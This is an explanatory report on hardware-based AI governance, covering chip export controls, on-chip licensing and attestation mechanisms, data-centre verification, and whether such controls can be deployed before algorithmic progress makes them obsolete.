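# Hardware-based AI governance and the pace of AI progress: can controls on chips be deployed before they are out of date?

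## What is hardware-based compute governance, and why does its timing matter?

Hardware-based compute governance is the regulation of artificial intelligence (AI) through the physical machines that train and run it. "Compute" means computing power. A government might restrict who can buy the most powerful AI chips, require those chips to report their location, or inspect the buildings that house them. Some such measures are already law, such as the export controls that the United States introduced in October 2022, while others exist only as designs. They all take time to put into effect, and they depend on facts about how companies build AI that change from year to year, such as how many chips a powerful model needs.

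### Chips, data centres and FLOP

An AI chip is a processor that performs many simple calculations at once. Nvidia designs the chips that provide most of the world's AI computing power, or compute, according to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the resources going into AI. These chips descend from graphics processing units (GPUs), which firms first developed to draw images on screens. A floating-point operation, or FLOP, is a single calculation on numbers with decimal places, such as multiplying two of them. Total FLOP measures the amount of work in a computing job, and FLOP per second measures a chip's speed.

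The H100, an Nvidia chip that analysts use as a unit for counting compute, has a peak speed of about 990 trillion FLOP per second. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, assume that a training job gets about 30% of that peak. At that rate, performing 10^26 FLOP would take one H100 more than 10,000 years, and 40,000 H100s a little over three months. A 2023 US executive order (revoked in January 2025) required developers to report models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP.

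So developers gather the chips in data centres. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* reports that OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, uses as much electricity as Seattle, costs $32 billion for construction and equipment, and takes around two years to build. At such a site, a cabinet a little over two metres tall can hold 72 GPUs and draw more than 100 kilowatts, about ten times the load of a cabinet in an ordinary data centre. Air cannot carry away that much heat, so operators use liquid cooling, with rows of large outdoor machinery that are visible in satellite images.

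The chips are used mainly for training and inference. Training builds a model by running huge amounts of data through it and adjusting its weights, the internal numbers that determine its behaviour. Inference is running the finished model, for example to answer a user's question. One training run takes far more compute than one answer, but popular products produce so many answers that inference can also take a large share of a company's compute. In 2025, OpenAI used roughly half its compute for inference and the rest for research and training, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026).

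Most proposals target training because it takes far more hardware than running the finished model, which is called inference. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) notes that a leading model may need 10,000 or 100,000 GPUs to train, but a cluster of only a few can then run it. The weights of the largest openly downloadable models take up about one terabyte, which fits on an ordinary hard drive, and nobody can prove to a distrustful outsider that every copy has been deleted. A government can therefore stop a dangerous model much more easily before it exists than after. Barnett adds that the sharp line between training and inference is a feature of how AI is currently built and could blur.

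### Why regulators look to hardware

Developers also need data, algorithms and skilled people, and a regulator could in principle try to control any of these. Sastry and colleagues argue that compute is the most practical target because it can be detected, withheld and measured, and because few firms make advanced chips.

AI data centres are detectable because the buildings are large. Epoch AI tracks them using satellite images, public permits and other open sources, and by late 2025, 13 American sites in its database held about 15% of all the AI compute that chip firms had delivered worldwide. But an owner could hide a data centre underground or inside another industrial plant, and satellite images don't show what the chips are computing.

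A good is excludable if its holder can keep others from using it. Chips are excludable because whoever holds one can unplug it. Two customers also cannot use the same computing time. Algorithms are harder to restrict, since anyone who has downloaded a paper can copy it at almost no cost. Sastry and colleagues note that the US government tried and failed to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm in the 1970s.

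Compute is quantifiable because an inspector can count chips and look up their speed, memory and connection bandwidth. But it is only a rough proxy for danger, which is what regulators care about. AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins with superhuman accuracy, took fewer than 10^23 operations to train. A rule that looks only at very large training runs would miss a specialised model trained with that little compute, regardless of what it could do.

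The supply chain for advanced AI chips is also concentrated in a few companies. In 2024 a single Taiwanese company, TSMC, manufactured the large majority of the most advanced AI chips, using lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML produced. Epoch AI finds that in 2025 four chip designers (Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon) took more than 90% of the world's supply of two critical inputs, high-bandwidth memory and the advanced packaging that joins memory to processor. Five large technology companies owned 71% of AI compute at the end of that year, by Epoch AI's count. A handful of governments could regulate most of these firms, but not most of the world's programmers.

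### Three families of instrument

On-chip mechanisms are functions in a chip, its firmware (low-level software that the maker can often update after sale) or its enclosure that report, prove or limit how the chip is used. *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), an early proposal from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, would put a security module on every high-performance data-centre AI chip. The module would stop the chip from working without current firmware and, where rules require one, an operating licence that the manufacturer or a regulator renews periodically. It would also support remote attestation, in which a chip gives a distant party cryptographic proof of its identity and the software it runs. Phones and game consoles have long used similar technology, but it is harder to secure a chip against an owner who has physical access to it and a strong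 motive to break its protections.

Export controls tied to chip specifications apply at the point of sale. The US rules score chips partly by total processing performance (TPP), which multiplies operations per second by the bit length of the numbers processed, and exporters need a licence to send chips above the limits to certain countries. Such rules can take effect without any change to chip designs, although firms may well redesign chips afterwards to stay under the limit. CNAS's *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024) points out that, as chips and algorithms improve, any particular dangerous ability can be achieved with more modest hardware, so controls meant to deny that ability must keep widening. The United States tightened its rules in October 2023, and again late in 2024 to cover chips with advanced high-bandwidth memory.

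Data-centre verification means checking what happens inside data centres. In the regime Barnett describes, states would move all but small clusters of AI chips into monitored sites, track new chips from the factory, and let rival states confirm that nobody is running prohibited training. Inspectors could visit, meter the power supply, or compare an operator's declared uses with records of all the work the chips did, a method known as compute accounting. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) lists physical inspection among the methods states could use now. It is much harder to verify the computation itself without reading a company's code or exposing military secrets. The approach also assumes that powerful models are trained on large clusters and that small clusters can safely go unmonitored.

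### Lead time and useful life

The lead time of a mechanism is the time from the decision to adopt it until it covers enough of the computing power in use to matter. Engineers must first research a new security feature and design it into a chip. Factories must then produce the chip, and customers must buy enough of them for the feature to spread through the installed base (all AI chips in use, counted by computing power). Legislators or treaty negotiators also need time, but they can work in parallel with the engineers. An export rule skips most of these stages, and a firmware update may skip manufacturing.

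How much coverage regulators need depends on their aim. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) concedes that existing chips will stay outside any new mechanism for a substantial period, but argues that regulators need only govern new compute entering the market, because the ungoverned share shrinks as new chips spread. Rapid growth supports this view. Epoch AI finds that quarterly additions of computing capacity have grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Barnett's argument, which concerns a prohibition, implies that regulators should measure the absolute number of untracked chips instead, since a large enough number could train a dangerous model however small their share. Chip firms had sold the equivalent of roughly 20 million H100s by the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI, and just 0.2% of those, or 40,000, could perform 10^26 FLOP in about three months. A gap of that size is acceptable to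 a regulator who wants to know what most of the industry is doing, but not to one who must rule out even a single secret training run.

A mechanism's useful life is the time until an assumption it depends on is no longer true enough for the mechanism to work. This varies between mechanisms, even on the same chip. A cap on the FLOP that a chip may use for training no longer serves its purpose once training a dangerous model takes fewer FLOP than the cap allows. A location check can still work after that, but it fails if owners learn to fake the signal, or if the country it was meant to keep chips out of starts making equally good ones.

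If a mechanism's useful life and lead time are both counted from the day of the decision, it helps only for its useful life minus its lead time. If the lead time is longer, the mechanism never helps.

Suppose a government wants to keep anyone from training a model with some dangerous ability outside monitored data centres. Training such a model takes 10^26 FLOP today, and the largest cluster likely to escape monitoring could manage 10^24, so the government has a safety margin of a factor of 100. If better methods cut the compute needed threefold every year, the margin lasts for log 100 / log 3, or about 4.2 years. Monitoring that takes four years to build and spread would then be useful for about two months. If the compute needed falls tenfold a year instead, the margin is gone after two years, and the monitoring arrives two years late.

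Because the time gained grows only with the logarithm of the margin, a margin ten times as wide adds just 2.1 years if compute needs fall threefold a year. The government could gain the same time by halving its lead time and leaving the margin unchanged. The example is optimistic in one respect, because it leaves out the growing speed of the unmonitored chips. The result also depends heavily on how fast compute needs fall, and the estimates that Barnett collects range from threefold to sixtyfold a year.

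### How the timing worry developed

By early 2024, separate publications had covered the two quantities in this subtraction. Sastry and colleagues addressed useful life, arguing that compute governance works best when a given capability takes a lot of compute, compute is expensive, and using a lot of it requires a large data centre. They saw all three conditions slowly weakening, because algorithms were improving, a dollar bought more operations every year, and researchers were learning to split training runs between sites. They concluded that training a model to a given level becomes "somewhat less governable" each year.

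They did not think this was fatal. The compute needed for any fixed level of capability falls, but the compute needed for the most capable models had been rising, so a regulator concerned with the frontier would still find it in a few very large data centres. That reply holds for the frontier, but it does little for a government worried about one specific ability, such as help with designing a pathogen, which stays dangerous long after more capable models appear.

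A month earlier, CNAS had warned that developing and deploying on-chip mechanisms would take "months in the most optimistic case, years in the most likely case", while the need for them could become acute within several years. It concluded that governments should start before they were certain. To limit the harm if they turned out to be wrong, it sensibly proposed requiring the security features in new chips now and leaving them unused until there is a reason to switch them on.

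*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) suggests that caps on compute would have to be very tight to slow algorithmic progress dramatically, which makes them an unpromising way to buy time. It also warns that compute governance could become ineffective if this progress continues at its current pace.

In April 2026 Ansari compared the time needed to develop and spread chip controls with the time left in which governments could require them. Governments can insist on a feature in every new advanced chip while a few firms in a few countries still make them all. Ansari estimates that this window will close in about 2032 on a pessimistic view and about 2036 on an optimistic one. Using CNAS's durations (18 months to four years of development, then four years to spread), work that began in April 2026 would finish between late 2031 and the spring of 2034. If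 the window closes in 2032, the fastest schedule would finish a few months before it closes and the slowest about two years after. If it closes in 2036, even the slowest would finish roughly two years before. These closing dates are Ansari's scenarios and do not come from a measured trend, so the safest conclusion is that the two periods are of similar length.

Barnett's paper of August 2026 adds that the window for these controls may close without anyone noticing. No one knows how many untracked chips would be too many, or how to measure whether a model has crossed the relevant threshold. Barnett also classes the spread of hardware as difficult to reverse and algorithmic progress as almost impossible to reverse, and so argues for acting early and keeping options open. The argument is strong for measures that have little downside if they turn out to be unnecessary, such as tracking who owns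 the chips, but weaker for measures like a remote off-switch, which Sastry and colleagues warn an attacker could use against the infrastructure that contains it.

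## How do on-chip mechanisms work, and which exist today?

Most proposals for on-chip mechanisms build on security features that chip firms already sell for another purpose. Nvidia added them to the H100 so that customers could run sensitive work in someone else's data centre without the operator reading their data. A regulator has a harder problem, because the party it wants to check usually owns the chips.

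### Security features already on commercial chips

The most basic feature is secure boot, which controls what firmware a chip will run. The manufacturer signs each firmware version with a private key (a number it keeps secret), and the chip checks the signature with a matching public key. According to *Confidential Compute on NVIDIA Hopper H100*, an Nvidia white paper (Nertney, 2023), the H100 does this every time it starts, and its hardware then blocks changes to the firmware until the next reset. A related feature, rollback protection, stores a minimum version number that can only rise, so an owner cannot go back to older firmware that has a known flaw or lacks a new restriction.

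Each H100 also has its own private key. Nvidia burns it into tiny fuses on the chip during manufacture and destroys every other copy. This device key makes remote attestation possible. A verifier sends the chip a random number, and the chip returns a report containing that number and measurements of its firmware and settings. The chip signs the report with a key whose certificates trace back to the device key. The verifier checks that Nvidia issued those certificates and has not revoked them, then compares the measurements with the values Nvidia lists for that model. Because the random number is new each time, an owner cannot pass off an old report as a current one. The report doesn't reveal what the chip is computing.

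A trusted execution environment is a sealed-off part of a computer that hides code and data even from the machine's administrator. On H100 systems, it extends from the server's central processor to the GPU, and data passing between the two is encrypted. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) describes two companies, EQTY Lab and Mithril Security, that were using such environments to record how a developer trained a model. In EQTY Lab's version, the processors use built-in keys to sign a record of the software and data, and an auditor compares it with the developer's logs. The developer can still do other training outside the environment, where it leaves no record. As of April 2025, Nvidia's early release of the technology also worked only within a single server, while the largest training runs use thousands.

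Performance counters tally events inside the chip, including FLOP, memory accesses and data sent to other chips. Engineers use them to find slow code, and they could also measure compute use. However, the H100 turns them off in its full confidential mode because the readings could leak what a customer is doing. The counters are therefore unavailable in the mode that best proves what software ran. Nvidia offers a development mode that keeps both the encryption and the counters on, which suggests that the conflict is a design choice a manufacturer could resolve.

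### Operating licences

*Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design* (Petrie, 2024) describes how a firmware update could add operating licences to chips that have secure boot, rollback protection and some memory that the owner cannot rewrite. Public documents suggest that the H100 has all three.

Each licence is a small file, signed by the regulator, that identifies one chip, carries a serial number and grants a certain number of clock cycles, the basic time steps of a processor's work. When the chip starts, it checks that the signature is valid, that the licence is for that chip, and that the serial number is higher than any it has already used. It then records the serial number and counts down the cycles as it works. At zero, it stops until the owner supplies another licence. The owner can deliver the file by hand, so the chip never has to connect to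 the internet. Petrie's example licence grants 10^15 cycles, which would last just under six days on a chip running at two billion cycles per second.

The secure memory that records used licences may limit how many a chip can accept. Petrie guesses that a chip might have only tens or hundreds of spare bits for this. If it had 100 and each licence used up one, six-day licences would run out after 600 days. The regulator could issue longer licences, but a chip could then run for longer after the regulator decided not to renew. The chip could instead require new authorisation every time it starts, which needs no such memory but makes the system more complicated.

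Licensing assumes very little about how AI is trained. The chip measures its own running time and blocks all further use when its allowance runs out, so the mechanism still works when algorithms improve, as long as dangerous training still needs licensed chips. The drawback is that a licence is granted based on who owns the chip, so the owner can train anything on it until the allowance runs out.

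Similar products exist, such as Intel On Demand, through which Intel sells some processor features by licence. Petrie estimates that a robust firmware version for AI chips would take about six months to develop. Owners of chips already sold would still have to install it. Petrie suggests requiring this by law, or making it a condition of future purchases or of the warranty.

### Thousands of small off-switches

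The firmware design has few points of failure, and an owner who defeats one of them may gain full use of the chip. Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, proposes spreading the check across thousands of small "security blocks" inside the chip. Each block generates a random number, which the owner passes to the licensing authority. The authority returns a licence valid only for that number. The block verifies the licence's signature and adds to its allowance, which starts at zero whenever the chip powers on and falls with every operation.

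Each block also does a small job the chip needs, such as adding numbers or routing data. If the allowance runs out, the block stops doing that job and the chip's results are wrong. To use an unlicensed chip, an owner would have to defeat most of the blocks without damaging the circuits around them. The main design stores only public keys on the chip, so there is no secret to steal.

A block needs about 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would use 400 million, or 0.5% of the H100's 80 billion. Ansari thinks 40,000 is barely enough once designers add the protections that makers of smartcards and payment terminals have found necessary. Blocks three times the size would add little cost, since they would still use only 1.5% of the transistors. Security is the bigger concern, because a flaw shared by all the blocks would cancel the benefit of having thousands of them. Petrie proposes mixing several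 block designs on each chip, which seems a good solution.

Running the system might be harder than building it. Petrie calculates that a million chips with 1,000 blocks each, assuming two licences per block per day, would need two billion licences a day. Every restart would also require a new set. Computers can sign that many, but a large part of the world's AI industry would depend on the signing service staying online. The blocks also require new silicon, so no update could add them to chips already in use.

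### The flexible guarantee processor

A flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or FlexHEG, would let an owner prove facts about the work a chip does, whereas licences and security blocks can only allow the chip to work or stop it. *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2024) sets out the original design, which puts a second, smaller processor beside each AI chip and seals both in a protective enclosure. This guarantee processor sits between the chip and the outside world, where it can inspect, sign, encrypt or block data and instructions as they pass. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) explains that enforcement is optional, so an owner could use the processor only to back up claims that a regulator or treaty partner has asked for.

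The rules are software, so authorised parties can replace those that no longer fit how companies train models without new hardware. This is the designers' main answer to the problem of short useful lives. But the processor can only enforce rules it can check. Petrie and Aarne would have developers declare each operation, such as multiplying two blocks of numbers, while the guarantee processor recomputes a random sample of the results. They suggest making this processor about as powerful as one of the 192 computing units on Nvidia's Blackwell chip, the H100's successor. Some current models route data differently depending on its content, so developers cannot declare the whole computation in advance and must declare operations as the work proceeds. Petrie and Aarne expect this part to need significant research.

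Building such a processor into the AI chip gives the best security, but it requires new silicon and the chip designer's help. Petrie and Aarne favour starting with the network card, which connects a chip to the rest of its cluster, because outside firms already make replacements for it and much of the relevant data passes through it. Using firmware or ordinary software instead would be quicker still to deploy, but would rely on whatever protection the chip already has.

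### Counting FLOP across a cluster

A guarantee processor could, for example, enforce a cap on the total FLOP used to train a model, which is the measure most compute thresholds use. Counting operations on one chip is fairly easy, but adding them up across thousands of chips that keep sending each other results is harder. Suppose one chip performs 2,000 operations and sends the result to another, which performs 1,000 more and sends it back. If the chips passed along only a running total, the first would add the returning 3,000 to its own 2,000 and record 5,000 instead of the correct 3,000.

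Petrie and Aarne avoid this by having each guarantee processor keep a list with a separate count for every chip whose work could have affected its data. The processor attaches the whole list to everything it sends. The recipient adds any chips missing from its own list and, where both lists include the same chip, keeps the higher count. A list covering a million chips would take up about 30 megabytes, which is small compared with the data that chips in a training cluster already exchange.

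A developer could try to get around the cap by stopping just below it, exporting the partly trained model and feeding it into a "new" run as ordinary data. The designers would therefore have auditors vouch for incoming data, or delay it for a set time. With a cap of 10^26 FLOP and a three-month delay, they calculate that reaching 10^27 would take at least 30 months. But if algorithmic progress cuts the compute needed for a given capability threefold a year, a model that takes 10^27 FLOP today will fit under the cap in about 25 months, so the developer could get there sooner by waiting.

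The count also relies on training compute being a good guide to what a model can do. Ansari lists several ways around this, such as fine-tuning (further training of a finished model), which typically takes less than 1% of the original compute. A cheaper meter could reuse existing performance counters with new firmware. Engineers designed those counters for debugging, so Ansari considers this the weakest option against a hostile owner, but good enough for domestic rules where cloud companies cooperate.

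### Limiting how many chips can work together

Chips in a training cluster exchange large amounts of data, so a regulator could restrict the connections between them. One proposal, which came out of a request for comment by the US Bureau of Industry and Security, would let a small authorised group of chips communicate at full speed but limit traffic with any other chip to less than one gigabyte per second, compared with 900 gigabytes per second on the H100's fastest links. Owners could run small jobs normally but could not join their groups into one large cluster.

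In another version, guarantee processors would encrypt outgoing data so that only approved chips could read it, and a regulator could ask to see the list of approved chips before a run began. Petrie and Aarne estimate that encrypting all traffic on the H100's fastest links would use about 3% of the chip's computing power, or less with dedicated circuits. Encryption would also protect model weights from theft, as O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues point out in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025), so chip owners might accept it for their own reasons.

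A speed limit works only if training needs fast links, which looks doubtful. Ansari cites startups that have trained models with up to 10 billion parameters (a model's adjustable numbers) across continents at ordinary internet speeds. One of these efforts, INTELLECT-1, synchronised its machines only once every 38 minutes. The proposed limit of one gigabyte per second is faster than most internet connections, so it would hardly have slowed that training. These models are small by current standards, and it is less clear that the method works at the frontier. Encryption is harder to get around because it can block slow connections as well as fast ones, although an owner must still be able to take some results out of the cluster. Either approach needs new chips or new network hardware, but limits on a data centre's external network equipment could come sooner.

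### How mature are these mechanisms?

Ansari surveyed hardware proposals published from 2022 onwards, merged overlapping ones into 20 mechanisms, and rated how close each is to use on a four-point scale. "Currently deployable" mechanisms have a production system or functional prototype. "Near-term" mechanisms need engineering but no basic research. Those that "require R&D" are plausible but have no working prototype, and "speculative" ones have no clear path to being built. Where sources disagreed, Ansari took the more cautious view. Ansari based the ratings on the literature and did not test hardware.

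| Mechanism | What it needs | Ansari's rating |
|---|---|---|
| Remote attestation | Features already on chips such as the H100, then stronger physical protection | Near-term with commercial security; requires R&D against hostile states |
| Proof of workload from a trusted execution environment | Support for whole clusters | Requires R&D |
| Operating licences enforced by the chip | Firmware at first, hardened hardware later | Requires R&D |
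| Security blocks | New silicon | Requires R&D |
| On-chip FLOP counting | Adapted counters, or a guarantee processor | Requires R&D |
| FlexHEG claims | Guarantee processor and enclosure | Requires R&D |
| On-chip linking limits | New silicon or network hardware | Speculative |
| Joint approval of training runs by several governments | Shared cryptographic keys and agreed procedures | Speculative |

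The mechanisms that Ansari rates as deployable today all work from outside the chip. They include cloud billing records, power monitoring, physical inspections and export controls. These suit a domestic regulator, which has legal power over the companies involved. Treaty partners have no such power over each other and would want proof that doesn't depend on the other side's honesty. Ansari's main finding is that the mechanisms a treaty most needs, including on-chip metering, proof of training and hardware off-switches, are the least mature.

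How much the immaturity of on-chip mechanisms matters depends on the treaty. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) compared eight proposals for international AI agreements in *How to Catch a GPU*. Seven rely on on-site inspectors, five restrict the speed of links between chips, four include on-chip verification, four include kill switches and three use firmware licensing. Koopmanschap and Barten argue that if inspectors are already in the building, cutting the power works as a last resort, and that on-chip methods are useful mainly because they let permitted work continue. On that view, a treaty that stops nearly all advanced training could work without on-chip mechanisms, while one that allows some training would need them much more.

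Recent prototypes mostly support the ratings. In August 2024, Petrie and colleagues reported that work was under way on a FlexHEG proof of concept made from off-the-shelf parts, at less than $5,000 per unit. By April 2025, a prototype was using detailed power measurements to monitor a chip. This work seems to conflict with a rating that, taken literally, means no working prototype exists, but the team did not intend the proof of concept to meet all of its security requirements, and power readings fall far short of a verified record of every operation.

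*Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Saleh K., 2026) describes a different method that needs no trusted firmware or manufacturer's counters. It runs several kinds of test work on a GPU, including large matrix multiplications and a check on whether data is in the GPU's own memory, and uses the timings to infer how the chip is being used. This gives statistical signs of activity but does not count the FLOP that went into a particular model, so the method can help with monitoring but does not supply the proof that a treaty would need.

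### Tamper-evident and tamper-proof chips

An owner's physical access to a chip weakens every mechanism described above. According to Nvidia's white paper, the H100's confidential mode does not protect against sophisticated physical attacks. Ansari argues that imperfect protection can still be useful, because companies and criminal groups will mostly comply if cheating costs more than complying, and even a state would struggle to alter thousands of chips one at a time.

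A tamper-evident enclosure shows afterwards that someone has opened it. The methods can be fairly simple, such as the seals and cameras that inspectors use to monitor nuclear material. They deter an owner who wants to cheat in secret, provided that someone inspects the enclosure, but they don't stop a government that has decided to leave a treaty openly. That requires a tamper-responsive enclosure, which detects the intrusion and permanently disables the chip before the intruder can bypass the rules. This is the usual route towards a "tamper-proof" chip.

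An enclosure that can destroy a chip takes longer to develop because it has to work nearly perfectly. A false alarm would ruin an expensive chip. The sensors must keep running when someone cuts the power, so the enclosure needs a battery, and it may have only thousandths of a second to respond. It must also let out up to 1,200 watts of heat from a recent Nvidia chip, and AI chips fail often enough that technicians need a safe way to replace them. IBM and Private Machines sell small security processors with the highest US government rating for physical protection, but AI chips give off far more heat than these processors do. Public research also hasn't established how much it would cost a state to break into even the best enclosures.

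Petrie and Aarne think a basic tamper-evident design could be ready within one to three years, whereas Ansari reports that high physical security for FlexHEG could take several years. CNAS would start with firmware licences on exported chips, then add tamper evidence, then harden later generations. Ansari considers tamper evidence the right standard for treaties, comparing it to the International Atomic Energy Agency's (IAEA) inspections of nuclear sites. This standard seems right for chips in declared data centres, but it suits off-switches for smuggled chips less well, because inspectors would have to find the chips first.

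### Privacy, sovereignty and abuse

A device that monitors everything entering and leaving a chip could expose trade secrets or become a tool of surveillance. The designers say the guarantee processor would run its checks locally and send nothing without the owner's permission. It could reduce a detailed record to a single signed statement, such as that a model took less than a given number of FLOP to train. They would also publish the design so that anyone could look for back doors. A factory could still build something different, so Petrie and Aarne suggest scanning randomly chosen chips and comparing them with the published design. Ansari thinks some tension will remain, because stronger proof usually means revealing more.

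Sovereignty is a harder problem, because a remote off-switch would give the few countries that make advanced AI chips power over everyone else's computing. The IAEA, by comparison, cannot switch off a member's reactors from abroad. Petrie and colleagues propose that chips accept new rules only if a quorum of authorised parties has signed them, so that no single government could impose its own. A quorum is riskier for licences that expire, because the chips stop if too few parties sign the renewal. If three of five governments must sign, any three can shut everyone down by refusing, and if all five must sign, any one can. Ansari found no detailed design for sharing this authority.

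Even a legitimate authority might later abuse its position, for example to suppress research or protect established companies. A thief who stole the signing keys could issue unlimited licences, and destroying every copy of the keys could disable the chips for good. Petrie recommends keeping backups in several countries and using different keys for different batches of chips. To guard against abuse by the authority, the FlexHEG designers suggest that owners who reject new rules should always be able to fall back to a minimal set, such as a limit on cluster size. Petrie and Aarne acknowledge that if someone later finds a security flaw in the fallback version, nobody can fix it without the owners' cooperation.

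## How long does a new chip feature take to reach the chips in use?

A feature that needs new circuits requires a new chip. Developing one usually takes two to four years, the range that Hashrate Index's trade guide *AI ASICs Explained* gives for custom AI chips such as Google's TPUs. Customers must then buy enough of the new chips to outweigh the ones they already own. AI companies are buying chips so quickly that this second step may take less time than the first, though some published estimates treat it as the slower one.

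### From first plans to volume production

Chip firms rarely publish their internal schedules, so the durations given here for each stage are rough. Engineers start with the architecture, deciding how many computing units the chip will have, how much memory and power it will need, and which manufacturing process it will use. This often takes six months to a year. Adding a security feature is cheapest at this stage because the feature needs space on the chip and a connection to whatever data or instructions it has to check.

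The next stage is logic design, in which engineers describe the circuits in a language that resembles program code. During verification, which overlaps with logic design, other engineers simulate the circuits and look for mistakes that nobody could repair after manufacture. The two stages together tend to take a year or more. Security features are unusually hard to verify because they have to work both in normal use and when someone is trying to defeat them, as a chip's owner might try to break a licence check.

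Next, engineers turn the logic into an exact layout of billions of transistors and wires and send it to the factory. Sending the layout is called tape-out. The factory then makes masks, the patterned plates it uses to print each layer of the chip. Engineers can still fix small faults after tape-out by changing a few masks, as Nvidia did in 2024 to raise the share of Blackwell chips that worked. But adding a new security block would normally mean going back several stages.

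Fabrication at the most advanced factories takes about three months or more, since workers build up each chip layer by layer. Packaging comes next. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* explains that Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron ship most of the high-bandwidth memory to TSMC, which joins it to the processor. The chips then go through testing, by which point the manufacturer has to be ready to install a secret key in every chip if a mechanism needs one. Engineers spend several more months running real software on early samples before volume production begins.

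These last stages, from tape-out to first sales, took about a year for Nvidia's Rubin chip, even though Nvidia has more experience of making AI chips than any other firm. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in August 2025 that the company had taped out Rubin. According to Epoch AI, Nvidia had not recorded any Rubin sales by the end of its fiscal quarter in July 2026, although it has since started shipping the chip.

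### Why a yearly release doesn't mean a yearly design

Nvidia can release a chip every year because it works on several at once. The roadmap it presented in March 2025 had Rubin arriving in 2026, Rubin Ultra in 2027 and Feynman in 2028. Customers plan around these dates because they have to arrange power and cooling long before the chips arrive. A late change that made a chip hotter or larger could therefore disrupt customers' plans for their data centers as well as Nvidia's schedule.

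Suppose a government decided in December 2026 to require a new security circuit. Rubin is already shipping. If Rubin Ultra also needs a year between tape-out and sale, its design is finished or nearly finished. Feynman's architecture is probably settled too, although Nvidia might be able to add something small. The first generation that could include the circuit from the start would then go on sale in about 2029. Nvidia could move faster in an emergency, but it would have to delay a product worth tens of billions of dollars or accept less testing of a feature that hostile owners will attack.

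A mechanism outside the main chip can avoid much of this wait. For example, the guarantee processor in the FlexHEG design could sit on a network card, which has its own development schedule. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that adding a secure processor and tamper-proof enclosure to existing chips or servers would take one to three years. It estimates two to five years for new chips with stronger security, including the time for them to make up most of the compute in use. O'Gara and colleagues consider mechanisms less promising if they need major changes to AI chips, because those changes could take several years to reach production.

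### What the CNAS estimates rest on

The most widely used estimate of development time, 18 months to four years, comes from a January 2024 CNAS report. The estimate covers technical work by leading chip firms and depends mostly on how long they need to make chips tamper-evident or tamper-proof. CNAS thought the firms could add the other missing parts of its proposed security module with moderate effort. The report's summary does not link the estimate to how long any past chip project took, so it is best read as expert judgement.

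The figure also depends on who might attack the chip. *Can Hardware Save Us from Software?*, a forum essay that draws on the timetable in CNAS's report, gives months for firmware and four to eight years for fully tamper-proof hardware. The range of 18 months to four years therefore probably fits chips that inspectors can check better than chips that must resist a hostile state without inspections.

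The essay tentatively takes about a year off the longer estimate for progress since 2024. That deduction is doubtful because CNAS was estimating how long leading chip firms would need, and according to the essay those firms have not led the work on tamper protection. FlexHEG projects received about $4 million in November 2024, but the essay reports that none were active when it was written. If chip firms had started in January 2024, the fastest schedule would have finished in mid-2025. They did not, so almost all of the estimated 18 months to four years remains. The essay adds about another year for governments to write the requirements, since firms are unlikely to make a full effort before they know the rules.

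Ansari also attributes to CNAS an estimate of four more years for "sufficiently widespread deployment", which brings the total to five and a half to eight years. CNAS's summary includes the development range but not the four-year deployment period. Ansari does not say what percentage counts as "sufficiently widespread", which matters because reaching half of the world's AI compute takes far less time than reaching nearly all of it. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* allows at most five years for development and deployment together, so the two estimates differ by about three years at both ends.

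### The shorter firmware route

Firmware updates avoid both the design cycle and the wait for new chips to spread. In *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls*, Petrie estimates that a proof of concept for firmware licences would take three months and a robust version six. Petrie argues that the licences would probably be simpler than the limits on cryptocurrency mining that Nvidia added to some graphics cards in 2021, because a licence check doesn't have to work out what kind of job the chip is running. The estimates are rough because Nvidia does not publish many of the relevant details about its chips.

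The mining limits also illustrate the risk of introducing chip restrictions quickly. Within weeks of launching the first card that had them, Nvidia accidentally released software that removed the limit in some configurations. By 2022, outside developers had found ways to restore full mining speed on other cards. A government that wanted to train a secret model could spend much more money on breaking a restriction than card owners who only wanted to earn more from mining.

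Adding hardware to existing servers falls in between. *Can Hardware Save Us from Software?* cites an estimate of 2 to 4 years to deploy FlexHEG components this way if integration goes smoothly. Including development time, the author thinks tamper-evident retrofits backed by occasional inspections are feasible in 3 to 8 years, compared with 6 to 12 years for fully tamper-proof chips in major data centres.

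### How fast new chips take over

How fast a feature spreads through the chips in use depends mainly on how fast total compute is growing. Suppose total compute multiplies by *g* every year, every chip sold after a certain date has the feature, and nobody retires old chips. *t* years after that date, the old chips provide 1/*g*^*t* of all compute, and chips with the feature provide the rest.

Epoch AI's *AI chips* estimated in November 2026 that compute capacity had grown 2.6-fold over the past year. At that rate, chips already in use at the start of a year would provide 38% (1/2.6) of compute at the end of it, and new chips would provide the other 62%. The table shows how much these shares depend on the growth rate.

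| Yearly growth in total compute | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years | After 4 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | 33% | 56% | 70% | 80% |
| 2-fold | 50% | 75% | 88% | 94% |
| 2.6-fold | 62% | 85% | 94% | 98% |
| 3.3-fold | 70% | 91% | 97% | 99% |

Other measurements support growth of about 2.6-fold a year. Quarterly additions have grown 2.5-fold a year since 2024, and if that continues, the total stock of AI compute will settle at the same growth rate. The stock grew faster before. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that it tripled in 2025, and an older estimate put its growth since 2022 at 3.3-fold a year.

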